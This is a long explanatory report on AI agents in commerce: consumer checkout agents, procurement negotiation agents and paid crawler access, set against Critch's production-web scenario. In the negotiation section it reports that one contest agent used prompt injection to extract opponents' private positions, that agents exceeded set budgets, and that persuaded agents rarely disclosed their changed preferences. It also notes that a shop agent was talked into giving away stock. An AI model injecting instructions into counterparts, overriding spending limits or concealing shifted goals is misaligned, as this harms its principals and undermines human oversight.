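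Hodge would remove it as a bulk payment from a single payer, and it would fail even the permissive test because the average payment is far above a dollar. Ling and colleagues would probably class it as unattributed and count it only towards their upper bound, unless the steelmaker had joined Coinbase's catalogue. If a parent company had funded both firms' wallets, it might count as internal. Xiong and colleagues would see the steelmaker's income only if it had registered an agent with its own wallet and received the money directly.

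The low estimates therefore can't rule out a few large deals of this kind. The upper bound does limit them, at least for payments on Base through the facilitators that Ling and colleagues included. Even if all $20.3 million were independent trade, that would be about $2.2 million a month, which 44 such steel orders would use up. But if the two firms settled by bank transfer, the sale would not appear in any of these studies.

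## Agents at the consumer checkout

Card and bank payments leave no public record, but several companies that handle online shopping published their own figures on AI agents in late 2026. Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that agents placed $20 million in orders through Stripe in the four days from Black Friday (27 November) to Cyber Monday. By comparison, x402 took more than a year to reach $19 million, excluding payments that Artemis classed as manufactured.

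### Asking, filling the cart and paying

People use AI to shop in three ways. They can ask it which television to buy and then go to a shop themselves. They can let it fill a cart, then check the cart and pay themselves. Or they can have an agent complete the payment, perhaps after they approve the total.

Most of the headline numbers count website visits or shoppers who consult AI, not purchases. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) cites Adobe's finding that AI-generated traffic to US retail websites was up 91% on the year before, and Salesforce's finding that visits referred by AI rose 123%. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI. According to Angelo's *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (2026), the cybersecurity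 company Cheq recorded a 100-fold surge in traffic from agents, but an agent that compares ten shops makes at least ten visits and may buy nothing.

Shoppers' use of AI to ask about purchases is also growing more slowly than before. The traffic Adobe measured was up 1,373% from 2024, to nearly 15 times its earlier level. It less than doubled in the second of those two years, so it must have grown almost eightfold in the first.

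The largest dollar figures cover sales that AI influenced. Salesforce forecast that AI would drive $75.8 billion of $357 billion in global Cyber Week spending, or about 21%. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from a company that screens online orders for fraud, says that AI-influenced sales usually include any purchase in which AI played a part. A purchase could count if the shopper asked a chatbot for gift ideas and then paid in the usual way.

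Separate figures for carts filled by AI agents are rare, although shops offer the service. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes one such service from the American retailer Target. A ChatGPT user tells Target's assistant about an occasion, such as a party, and gets a set of products to buy in a single checkout.

Forter and Stripe define agent purchases most narrowly. Forter counts an order only if an agent placed it. Stripe counts purchases made through Link, its digital wallet, when a user told an agent to complete them. It leaves out searching and comparing, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026).

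### The end of Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, its first attempt to sell goods inside ChatGPT, in September 2025 (Fortune, *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, 2025). It withdrew the feature in March 2026. Instant Checkout used ACP, so ChatGPT could help choose the product, but a person approved every order.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI charged merchants 4% of each sale, which the merchants considered too expensive. A shop that makes $5 of profit on a $100 order would have given up $4 of that profit. The fee might be worth paying for a new customer, but not for one who would have bought from the shop anyway.

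A shop also had to support the protocol before ChatGPT could sell its goods this way. Shoppers have little reason to use a checkout that few shops accept, and shops gain little by adding it until more shoppers use it. New marketplaces often have this problem.

Newer agents avoid the problem by using the shop's ordinary web pages. They browse, add items to the cart, fill in the forms and pay, as a person would. Only 15% of the agent orders that Forter saw in the week of 7 September 2026 went through shops' own pages, but 80% did in the week of 23 November. Orders through protocols such as ACP probably still grew. Forter's total rose about 16-fold between the start of September and the end of November, so if the protocols' share fell from 85% to 20%, the number of protocol orders would still have nearly quadrupled. ChatGPT kept using ACP after Instant Checkout ended, and placed 18% of agent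 orders through it in the week before Cyber Monday.

### Muse and Dots ask before they pay

Meta introduced Muse, its personal agent, on 8 September 2026. Muse works on its own computer in the cloud, where it can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that the agent will check with the user before it buys anything. Muse pays through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, and Stripe says users are asked in the chat to approve the total of every purchase. If a shop doesn't accept Link, the wallet creates a single-use card for the approved purchase.

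On 13 November, OpenAI gave Dots, its personal agents, a way to pay called ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says every purchase requires a security check. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. At first only US subscribers to the Pro plan could use the wallet, so Dots probably added little to the Black Friday figures two weeks later.

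Both products therefore started with human sign-off. OpenAI hopes to loosen this, and told Steele's readers to expect more delegation over time. In June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) had described a plan in which users would set spending caps, allowed merchants and approval rules, and agents could eventually buy within those limits without a manual checkout each time. Muse already has some of these controls. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). But both Meta and Stripe describe a check on every purchase.

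Meta executives told Axios that too many approval prompts can lead users to approve them by reflex. Techlicious makes the same point, citing Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic calls the problem "approval fatigue". A high approval rate could also mean that most of the requests were fine, and people may look harder at a request to spend $200 than at a request to edit a file. None of the companies has published how often shoppers reject purchases that an agent proposes, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

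### Black Friday 2026, with denominators

Two more sources help put the Stripe and Forter figures in proportion. *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) covers Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, and cites an estimate from the consulting firm Bain. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) estimates the share of orders that agents placed.

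| Source | Agents' purchases | Comparison | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe, via Landymore | $20 million over four days | $40 billion in all Stripe payments over the same days of 2025, so 0.05% | Agent purchases outside Link |
| Forter | 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 season | $9.9 billion in all approved orders | The number of agent orders in either year |
| Shopify, via Ehsan | 3.3 times the sales through agents in its Shop app | The same channel a year earlier | The dollar amount |
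| Manic | About one order in 6,150 | All orders, so 0.016% | How far the estimate depends on one company's data |
| Bain, via Ehsan | 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of their value | Global e-commerce | Which purchases count as agentic |

Stripe's share is the most concrete, although the two figures behind it don't match perfectly. The $40 billion total is from 2025, and if Stripe's business grew by the 19% that Forter saw, the share would be closer to 0.04%. The total also covers all of Stripe's payments, while the agent figure covers a single wallet, so including agents that paid in other ways would raise the share.

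Agents accounted for one dollar in 2,000 at Stripe and one order in 6,150 in Manic's estimate. These could both be true if an agent's order was about three times the usual size. FinWave Japan gives an average of $248 for agent purchases over the Black Friday weekend, so the usual order would then be about $81. Shopify's merchants were close to that on Friday morning, when they took 27,000 orders a minute worth about $2.3 million, or $85 each. At Forter the gap was somewhat smaller, with $218 for ag
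 purchases and $98 for direct ones. These figures make Manic's estimate plausible but don't confirm it, because the companies have different customers.

Bain's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Its 0.4% share of transactions, or one in 250, is about 25 times Manic's estimate. It also implies that agents' orders are half the average size, whereas Stripe and Forter found them well above average. Bain must be counting other kinds of purchases, other countries, or both.

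Shopify's number may be the broadest of the group. Its president, Harley Finkelstein, described sales that "came through" AI agents, which could include orders in which the agent found the product and the shopper paid. In early November he also reported that AI traffic was up 2.6 times and orders 3.3 times in the third quarter, figures that cover shopping that starts with a question to an AI.

### How 197 times can still be almost nothing

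The size of the multiple depends mostly on how small the starting number was. If agents placed one order in a million in 2025, and total orders then grew by 19% while agent orders grew to 197 times their earlier number, agents would place only about one in 6,000 orders.

Stripe's data show how small the starting level could be. The value of agent purchases through Link reached 115 times its 1 September level, a rate of more than $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day. The starting level would then have been around $24,000 a day, or about 100 orders. If the peak was instead $5 million a day, the average over the long weekend, the starting level was nearer 185 orders. Meta introduced Muse a week after the 1 September baseline, and Muse went on to place 53% of the agent orders Forter saw in the week before Cyber Monday. Much of the growth since September therefore came from the launch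 of one product.

By contrast, Shopify's merchants would sell $20 million of goods in less than nine minutes at their Friday morning rate. Agent orders would have to grow another 20-fold to reach 1% of Stripe's 2025 holiday payments.

Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's chief economist, said the company was happy with the growth of what he called "a three-month-old technology". Brian Stempeck, a cofounder of Evertune, which tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth "definitely disappointing". They may have had different expectations. A company that had prepared for AI to be involved in a fifth of holiday sales could easily be disappointed by $20 million.

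Some of the increase was also seasonal. Agents' purchases through Link were 95% higher on Black Friday than on the previous Friday, but people buy more on Black Friday anyway. New users accounted for another large part, since 41% of those who bought through an agent over the four days had never done so before.

The evidence on whether shoppers will keep buying through agents is fairly encouraging for Stripe. Of those who had bought once through an agent, 56% did so again, and 78% of those who had made nine purchases made a tenth. But these shoppers chose to try an agent early, and later users may be less keen. January figures would be more informative than November's because they would show how much spending remains after the sales end.

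### Many people ask, but few trust it to pay

Wahba reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports a *Vogue Business* survey in which only 31% of respondents would hand their shopping to an agent, even if it knew their taste and past purchases, and 72% would not share their card details.

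Link and ChatGPT Wallet partly solve the card problem by hiding the card number from the agent, but poor choices are harder to fix. In the autumn of 2026, Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with games. It is therefore sensible for shoppers to insist on seeing the order first, because those who approve it without checking will sometimes get an unsuitable product.

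Distrust can't explain the whole gap between 23% of adults and one order in 6,150. Someone may trust agents in principle but not have one, or use one only to book an occasional flight. Sellers also limit access. Amazon keeps agents off its site, and eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's restrict what agents can do. And some people like shopping. Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director, told the *New York Times* that it is "not really a problem to be solved".

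These surveys and the wallet data also provide little information about China. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and owns the Taobao marketplace, and its affiliate Ant Group runs the payment service Alipay. An agent there can find, order and pay for a product within one group of related companies, with no outside shop to block it. That should make agent purchases easier to offer, and a Chinese total could be far larger than Stripe's. A fair comparison would still require knowing whether the user confirmed each order and whether a promotion paid for it.

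### What kind of trade this is

Nearly all of the spending that Stripe and Forter recorded appears to be delegated purchases from ordinary sellers, since the agents were buying the kinds of presents and trips that people buy for the holidays. Flights, travel and accommodation made up more than 40% of agents' spending through Link in early and mid-November. On Black Friday, retail made up 63%. In the week that ended on Cyber Monday, the largest retail category was furniture, electronics and appliances, followed by specialist shops and clothing.

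Most of it probably also had human approval. Muse and ChatGPT together placed 71% of the agent orders that Forter saw in the week before Cyber Monday. Muse prompts the user to approve each total, and users normally confirm ACP purchases as the last step. The remaining orders came mostly from Grok and Instinct, whose approval rules may differ.

There is hardly any evidence that sellers use agents to make decisions. When an agent clicks through a shop's website, the shop treats it like any other customer and charges the posted price. An order sent through a protocol reaches the checkout by a different route, but the shop still decides what to sell and at what price. Some shops let software set their prices, and a purchase from one of them would be closer to a deal between two programs. But it still isn't an agent-to-agent transaction if the human buyer approves the order.

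Muse's ability to negotiate comes closest to an exception. Meta suggests using it to sell a car for more or to lower a bill. If the buyer also used Muse, the two agents could agree on a price, much as Claude models did in *Project Deal*. But the buyer's Muse would have to ask before paying, so a person would still decide whether the sale went ahead.

These purchases include physical goods, which a production web would need and which are largely missing from the x402 data. But a sofa or laptop bought for someone's home is at the end of its supply chain. For such purchases to matter to Critch's scenario, agents would have to buy from other automated firms the steel, chips and machines used to make these goods.

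If OpenAI's plans work out, many shoppers will give their agents a standing budget instead of approving each purchase. Software would then make decisions that people make now, and the first of Critch's conditions would hold for more of the economy. The sellers would still be ordinary shops selling goods for people.

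## Agents in company purchasing and negotiation

The trade in Critch's story is mostly between firms, in things like steel, machines and computing power. Some large companies already let AI negotiate with their suppliers. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone do this for more deals than a human team could handle, and the terms are binding. But the published results mostly describe software that negotiates only for the buyer.

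### From request to invoice

Suppose a factory is running out of packaging. An employee files a request, and someone checks that it fits the company's budget and rules. A buyer then finds suppliers, compares their offers and negotiates. The company signs a contract with one supplier and sends an order. After the delivery, the accounts department checks the invoice and pays.

The table shows roughly how far agents had taken over these steps by 2026. The first four rows draw on Gartner's *Pactum AI*, a product listing for a company that sells negotiating agents, and on the cases in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025).

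| Step | What agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Check requests against company policy | Set the policy and handle exceptions |
| Supplier search | Compare offers and ask for quotes | Choose the suppliers that matter most |
| Negotiation | Trade offers within set limits | Approve every round, only the final deal, or nothing |
| Contract | Draft contracts and mark up routine ones | Usually approve a contract before it goes out |
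| Order | Little, as older software places repeat orders | Approve large or unusual orders |
| Invoice | Little, as older software matches invoices to orders | Settle disputes |

Companies are cautious about letting AI handle contracts. A multinational utility uses software from the legal technology company Luminance to find contracts it could renew early at a discount. The software drafts the renewal but doesn't send it to the supplier. The chipmaker AMD goes further and lets Luminance's software mark up routine agreements, such as non-disclosure agreements, on its own.

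A person may still have approved a binding deal. At Maersk, an expert approved the final agreement, and Revilla and Saenz classify both Maersk's and Vodafone's systems as "semi-autonomous". Their clearest case without human approval is Walmart, whose software negotiates restocking terms by itself for low-margin items the company buys often.

In an October 2026 podcast, which 鲍 summarises in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, Vladimir Keil, chief executive of Lio, a startup that sells purchasing agents, described how companies hand over control. At first, a person approves every round of a negotiation. As customers come to trust the agents, they let the agents negotiate alone over purchases of a few thousand dollars, and later over tens or even hundreds of thousands. For long-term supply contracts worth hundreds of millions, an engineer stays involved. This fits Critch's prediction that owners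 will gradually give up their check-ins, but so far companies are dropping them first where a mistake costs least.

### What automated negotiation has achieved

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, too many for its buyers to negotiate with individually. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues explain in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that about 20% had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Hiring more buyers would have cost more than the better terms were worth.

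Walmart has used a chatbot from Pactum for some of its supplier negotiations. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) cites a three-month pilot and a 68% success rate among the suppliers approached. The savings figures come mostly from Pactum, which has a commercial interest in them. In Fortune (2021), a Pactum founder put the gain at 2.8% to 6.8% of profitability per deal, and Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* later reported an average saving of 3%. About three-quarters of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human buyer, perhaps because many had never been offered a negotiation before.

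The 68% figure predates the release of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about today's language-model agents. Pactum now reports that the industrial company Honeywell has run more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%. Pactum also says its customers typically cut costs by 1% to 7%.

Pactum says that in a typical campaign, the customer sets its demands and limits once, and the agents then negotiate with every supplier on the list. These instructions are close to a standing budget, though they cover terms as well as money. But Van Hoek and colleagues describe the suppliers in Walmart's case as human, which makes them ordinary merchants in the grid. Many of the deals also improve the terms of existing trade, so a thousand new negotiations may add no new purchases.

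Keil makes a similar case for automating purchases under $50,000, which he thinks big companies rarely negotiate. He argues that even an imperfect agent is better than no negotiation, and that saving 1% on purchases is worth as much as 10% more sales. The 10% is probably too high. A company with $100 million in sales, $10 million in profit and $50 million in purchases would save $500,000, which is the profit on 5% more sales.

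### Automatic orders are much older

Companies' computers were ordering from each other decades before language models existed. With electronic data interchange (EDI), they exchange orders, confirmations, delivery notices and invoices as messages in a fixed format. An inventory program can send an order whenever stock falls to a set level:

reorder level = daily use × delivery time in days + safety stock

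A factory that uses 40 boxes a day, waits five days for a delivery and keeps 100 boxes in reserve would reorder when it had 300 left. The supplier's system checks its stock and confirms the order. Nobody has to approve it, and the goods are physical.

Firms' software has long bought physical inputs from other firms' software. In the grid, these orders pair a standing budget with an automated service. Neither program chooses its trading partner or bargains over the price, because people settled both in a contract.

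Language-model agents can do some of the work surrounding such an order. Keil estimates that 80% of purchasing work happens outside the company's main record-keeping system. The system might show an $8,000 purchase of aluminium, but not the 30 meetings, 500 emails and 20 spreadsheets that may have led to it. Unlike a fixed-format ordering system, an agent can read and write those emails.

Walmart's restocking deals suggest how language-model agents and older software could work together. An agent could agree the terms, and the older software could then place orders for as long as the terms lasted. If the supplier's negotiator were also an agent, one company could buy physical goods from another without a person deciding anything about that purchase. Observers could not detect this change from a rise in automatic orders, because the orders would look the same as before.

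### Why cheaper deals could mean more of them

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the cost of using a market helps determine what a firm does for itself. To buy a part, a firm has to find a supplier, learn the price, negotiate, write a contract and check that the supplier keeps to it. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that agents could do much of this at very low cost, which would change what firms make themselves and what they buy. Hadfield and Koh (2025) discuss the economics of AI agents more theoretically in the same volume.

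For example, suppose a firm can make a part for $100 or buy it for $92, but arranging the purchase costs another $15. Buying costs $107 in total, so the firm makes the part. If agents cut the cost of arranging the purchase to $5, the total falls to $97 and the firm buys instead.

But agents can also make a firm's own operations cheaper. If they reduced the cost of making the part to $95, the firm would go back to making it. Coase's reasoning therefore predicts more trade between firms only if agents reduce the cost of dealing with outsiders by more than they reduce the cost of working in-house.

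A firm that can search at low cost may also buy from a wider range of suppliers, including ones with no automation, so self-containment could fall even as trade grew. Self-containment would be more likely to rise if deals cost less with agents on both sides. Suppose arranging an order costs $5 when the supplier uses a salesperson and $1 when it uses an agent. The automated supplier could charge up to $4 more and still win the order. As with payment fees, that difference could decide many $100 orders but few $50,000 ones.

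Suppliers might also automate to keep up with requests from buyers' agents. An agent can ask 200 suppliers for a quote almost as easily as three, and it can keep many negotiations going at once because its time costs so little. Shahidi and colleagues warn of this kind of congestion, which employers already face when applicants use AI to send customised cover letters in bulk. Suppliers could charge for quotes, limit requests or let software answer them. Buyers' use of agents could then push sellers to adopt their own, even if the sellers gained little from them.

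### When agents bargain with each other

Since companies publish so little about deals with agents on both sides, experiments are the best source on how such deals might go. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market called *Magentic Marketplace*. Customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor, questioned the businesses' agents and decided whom to pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented, and no real money moved. The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

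benefit to the customer = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business provides everything the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $15 on average and the customer gets it for $12, the benefit is $30 − $12 = $18. If the customer also wanted live music and the restaurant has none, fit is 0 and the benefit is −$12.

When given the three best matches to choose from, agents using GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. With 100 results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

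The agents also tended to accept the first offer, which won 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. In such a market, a salesperson who took an hour to reply would almost always lose to software that replied in a second. This gives some experimental support to Critch and Russell's claim that automated firms will come to favour each other. But the result depends on a flaw in the buying agents. A company could require its agent to collect three offers before choosing, and the models tested were more than a year old by December 2026.

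MIT ran a much larger test of bargaining in February 2025. Entrants wrote instructions for agents that all used GPT-4o-mini, and the agents bargained in pairs over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, with imaginary goods and money. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) covers about 120,000 of these negotiations. The later published study covers more than 180,000, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

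Friendly agents did better overall because fewer of their negotiations broke down, but when they did reach a deal, they got less than dominant agents did. The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its goals and possible concessions before making an offer. Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection: it put instructions in its messages that tricked opponents into revealing their private negotiating positions, as PYMNTS reported. This would be a serious problem in company purchasing, where a supplier that learned the buyer's highest acceptable price could charge exactly that.

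In *Project Deal*, where the goods were real and employees got their money as gift cards, the model mattered more than the bargaining style. Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from telling an agent to be aggressive. But for the same item, sellers using the stronger model got $2.68 more on average and buyers using it paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, describes a study of retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more, which would be $1,000 on a $50,000 order. Companies that let software bargain for them therefore have a financial reason to use agents as capable as their trading partners'.

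More information doesn't always help an agent. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the software company Salesforce in which agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, warranty and delivery date. Sellers that knew the buyer's priorities did worse than sellers that didn't, and the share of failed deals rose from 13% to 22%. The informed agents could usually identify what the other side wanted, but the sellers conceded the buyer's preferred model, colour and interior without getting much in return, and the final price moved by less than $1,000.

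Some agents also exceeded their budgets. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer had a budget of $500 for an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900. A language model can therefore exceed a standing budget that exists only as an instruction. AP2 requires ordinary code to check each order against the buyer's limits, which would catch this kind of mistake.

It may be harder to catch an agent that has been talked into a bad choice. Salesforce also ran 4,400 simulations in which one or two agents tried to persuade a network of others. Persuaded agents began to repeat the argument to their neighbours, but agents acknowledged changing their minds in fewer than 0.2% of messages. A manager who read only the messages between a purchasing agent and its suppliers might not notice that the agent's preferences had changed.

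### Claude runs a shop

A production web would need software that can run a whole business as well as negotiate. Anthropic tested a very small version of this in Project Vend, where a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's office with help from the AI company Andon Labs. The Decoder reported that Claudius chose stock, set prices, managed inventory and dealt with customers. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and said it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

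In the first phase, the shop lost money because Claudius sold goods below cost and gave too many discounts. The customers and goods were real, but the dealings with suppliers were partly staged. According to Anthropic, Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without making this clear to Claudius, and Claudius's email tool could not send real emails. The experiment was therefore a better test of selling to people than of buying from other firms.

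For the second phase, Anthropic added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash to set goals and approve strategies. Anthropic says it also gave Claudius new tools, including a way to collect payment before ordering an item. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and the shop began to make money, but The Decoder still found serious flaws in how the agents worked on their own.

An AI manager supervising an AI shopkeeper resembles the automated firms in Critch's story, but people still restocked the shelves, and customers could talk the shopkeeper into discounts. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded a shop agent to give away its whole inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Newer models may be much harder to fool, since the first phase of Project Vend used Claude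 3.7 Sonnet, which was several generations old by late 2026. But a company that lets an agent sell goods worth millions would still want a minimum price that no conversation could change.

### The purchases outsiders can't count

Agents' purchases from other companies leave no public record, because contracts, orders and bank transfers between companies are private and companies don't have to report whether software negotiated a deal.

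Figures that companies volunteer suggest how much this could hide. Pactum reports that more than 50 large companies run $55 billion of spending through its software. That is the spending it helps manage, not the amount its agents have negotiated, and Pactum gives no time period for it. But if agents had made the decisions on both sides for 0.1% of that spending, Pactum's customers alone would account for $55 million, more than twice the $20.3 million upper bound that Ling and colleagues calculated for independent x402 trade on Base.

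Adoption figures suggest that deals with agents on both sides were rare until recently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, but the share using agents was below 10% in nearly every business function. If agents handled 5% of companies' purchases and, independently, 5% of their sales, they would be on both sides of 0.25% of deals. If those deals were of average size, they would total $2.5 billion for every trillion dollars of trade between companies.

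The real share could be much lower, since a company that uses purchasing agents may let them handle only a few small orders. It could also be higher, if the companies that adopt agents early trade mostly with each other. Either way, companies could be doing more unreported agent-to-agent trade than all the public x402 records contain. Pactum and its competitors could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the value of the deals their agents close without human approval, and how often the supplier also uses an agent.

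## Paid machine access to web pages and APIs

Software can buy web pages and API calls more easily than physical goods. The seller's computer can quote a price, check the payment and deliver within a second or two, with nothing to ship and usually nothing to negotiate. If programs do buy from each other, they will probably start with metered access, where the seller charges software for each page, query or API call.

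Website owners also have a reason to want paid machine access. Most sites let people read for free and earn money from advertising or subscriptions. Lohe, Ridgely and Papper argue in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* that this model fails when the visitor is a program, because a program ignores ads and has no use for a subscription to a site it reads once. They work for Cloudflare, which carries traffic between many websites and their visitors and sells tools for charging agents. Fortune (2026) reports that bots made 57.5% of web page requests on Cloudflare's network in June 2026. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had predicted in March that bots would not account for more than half until the end of 2027.

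These bots bring publishers few readers. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* cites data from TollBit, which charges bots on behalf of publishers. In the second quarter of 2026, AI apps sent European sites one visitor for every 227 pages their bots took, compared with one for every 150 in the first quarter.

### How a crawler pays for a page

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages in bulk, for instance to build a search engine or train an AI model. Cloudflare began a private test of a scheme called pay per crawl in July 2025. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes the exchange, which goes roughly like this:

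1. The crawler's operator registers with Cloudflare and publishes a cryptographic key. The crawler signs every request, so no other program can run up charges in its name.
2. The site's owner sets one price for the whole site and decides whether each crawler gets in free, pays or stays out.
3. The crawler asks for a page. If it has to pay, Cloudflare replies with code 402 and the price.
4. The crawler either leaves or repeats the request with a line accepting that exact price.
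5. Cloudflare sends the page and confirms the charge.
6. Cloudflare later adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and pays the site's owner.

A crawler can avoid a second request by stating a maximum price in its first. If the page costs one cent and the maximum is two cents, the crawler gets the page and pays one cent. If the maximum is half a cent, it gets only the price. The crawler doesn't need a language model for this, since it only has to compare two numbers.

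Unlike x402, pay per crawl requires both the crawler's operator and the site's owner to have Cloudflare accounts, and the owner manages payments through Stripe, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025). A crawler without an account cannot pay, so "charge" has the same effect on it as "block". An owner can therefore set a price for every page on a site even if no crawler that visits is able to pay it.

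The price is hard to set. Twipe, which works with news publishers, describes negotiations that start from the advertising revenue a site loses when nobody visits. If a site earns $10 per 1,000 page views, that is one cent a page. But where a person might open two search results, an AI system might read 100 pages to answer the same question. At that rate, the answer would cost a dollar. AI companies respond that they could not pay every publisher that much.

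Some buyers already pay more than a cent per page, but they pay scraping services rather than publishers. According to TollBit (2026), advanced services that collect pages and get round sites' defences against scraping charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, or 2.25 cents each. TollBit wants that business for itself, so it has a reason to stress the cost. Still, the price is some evidence that publishers struggle to sell pages mainly because buyers can get them without the publisher's consent.

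### The schemes that followed

By July 2026, Cloudflare was moving away from charging per crawl. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value" because a crawler might fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. More than half of crawls by well-behaved bots are of pages that have not changed since the last visit.

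The replacement, Pay Per Use, is meant to pay publishers when an AI service uses their work. Ceramic.ai, a search company, pays when a publisher's content appears in its results. You.com lets agents buy a single piece of premium content when they need it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that Cloudflare disclosed no prices for either arrangement. Use is also harder for publishers to verify, because a site's owner can count crawls but only the AI company knows which pages went into its answers. The version that entered testing in the autumn pays for the uses that buyers themselves report (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*). A publisher would need to trust those reports or have a right to audit them.

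Cloudflare's other new product, the Monetization Gateway, uses x402 to let sellers charge any program for any page, dataset or API. A seller might charge one cent for each request to part of a site, or up to $2 for an image, depending on the computing power it took. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* that a closed test for American buyers and sellers opened on 30 September, with wide availability planned by early 2027. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) lists Ceramic.ai and the investor network Stocktwits among the first sellers.

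In June 2026, ahead of Cloudflare, Amazon released an x402 option in CloudFront, the network that delivers web pages for its cloud customers. A site's owner adds a "Monetize" rule to the firewall, and CloudFront then blocks bots that have not paid. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and AWS Embed x402 Agent Payments at the Edge* (2026) reports that Amazon charges only its normal firewall prices for this. It also includes objections from programmers. One asked why a bot that can pass for a human visitor would choose to pay. Another asked which sales tax to add for an anonymous buyer, and whether 10,000 paid requests in a month could go on one invoice. Neither Amazon nor Cloudflare had answered the tax question by July.

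Really Simple Licensing (RSL) adds licence and payment terms to robots.txt, the file websites use to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Version 1.0 became an official specification in December 2025 with backing from Yahoo, Ziff Davis and O'Reilly Media, according to The Verge's *A pay-to-scrape AI licensing standard is now official*. Crawlers can ignore the file, and TollBit found that 30% of AI scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 went against robots.txt instructions, as Digiday reported. To enforce its terms, a publisher has to block the crawlers that ignore them or sue their operators.

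### Blocked, priced and paid

Companies publish large numbers for the requests they block or price, and almost nothing on how many anyone pays for:

| What the company counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI bot requests that Cloudflare blocked | July to early December 2025 | 416 billion |
| AI bot scrapes that TollBit detected | First half of 2026 | Over 22 billion |
| AI bots that TollBit sent to its paywall | First half of 2026 | Over 2.6 billion |
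| Requests that a bot paid for | | No figure from either company |

The first number comes from Prince, as reported by Search Engine Land, and the next two come from TollBit's *Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free*. Cloudflare blocked about 2.7 billion bot requests a day, as many as TollBit asked bots to pay for in six months.

The number of bots sent to TollBit's paywall rose from roughly 450 million a quarter, according to an earlier announcement by Akamai, to about 1.3 billion by 2026. However, their share of the scrapes TollBit detected fell from 30% to 12%. This may be because TollBit got better at detecting scrapers that nobody has yet managed to redirect.

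TollBit's chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, told Digiday that nearly 20% of its nearly 7,000 sites had earned money from the paywall, ranging from hundreds of dollars to tens of thousands a month. If each of those roughly 1,400 sites earned even $100 in the same month, the total would be $140,000, more than ten times what Hodge attributes to identifiable agents on x402.

Pay per crawl shows less sign of revenue. In May 2026, ten months after the launch, Cloudflare said on its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that it was "in discussions" about the scheme with a large technology platform. In July, Cloudflare still described the scheme as a private test.

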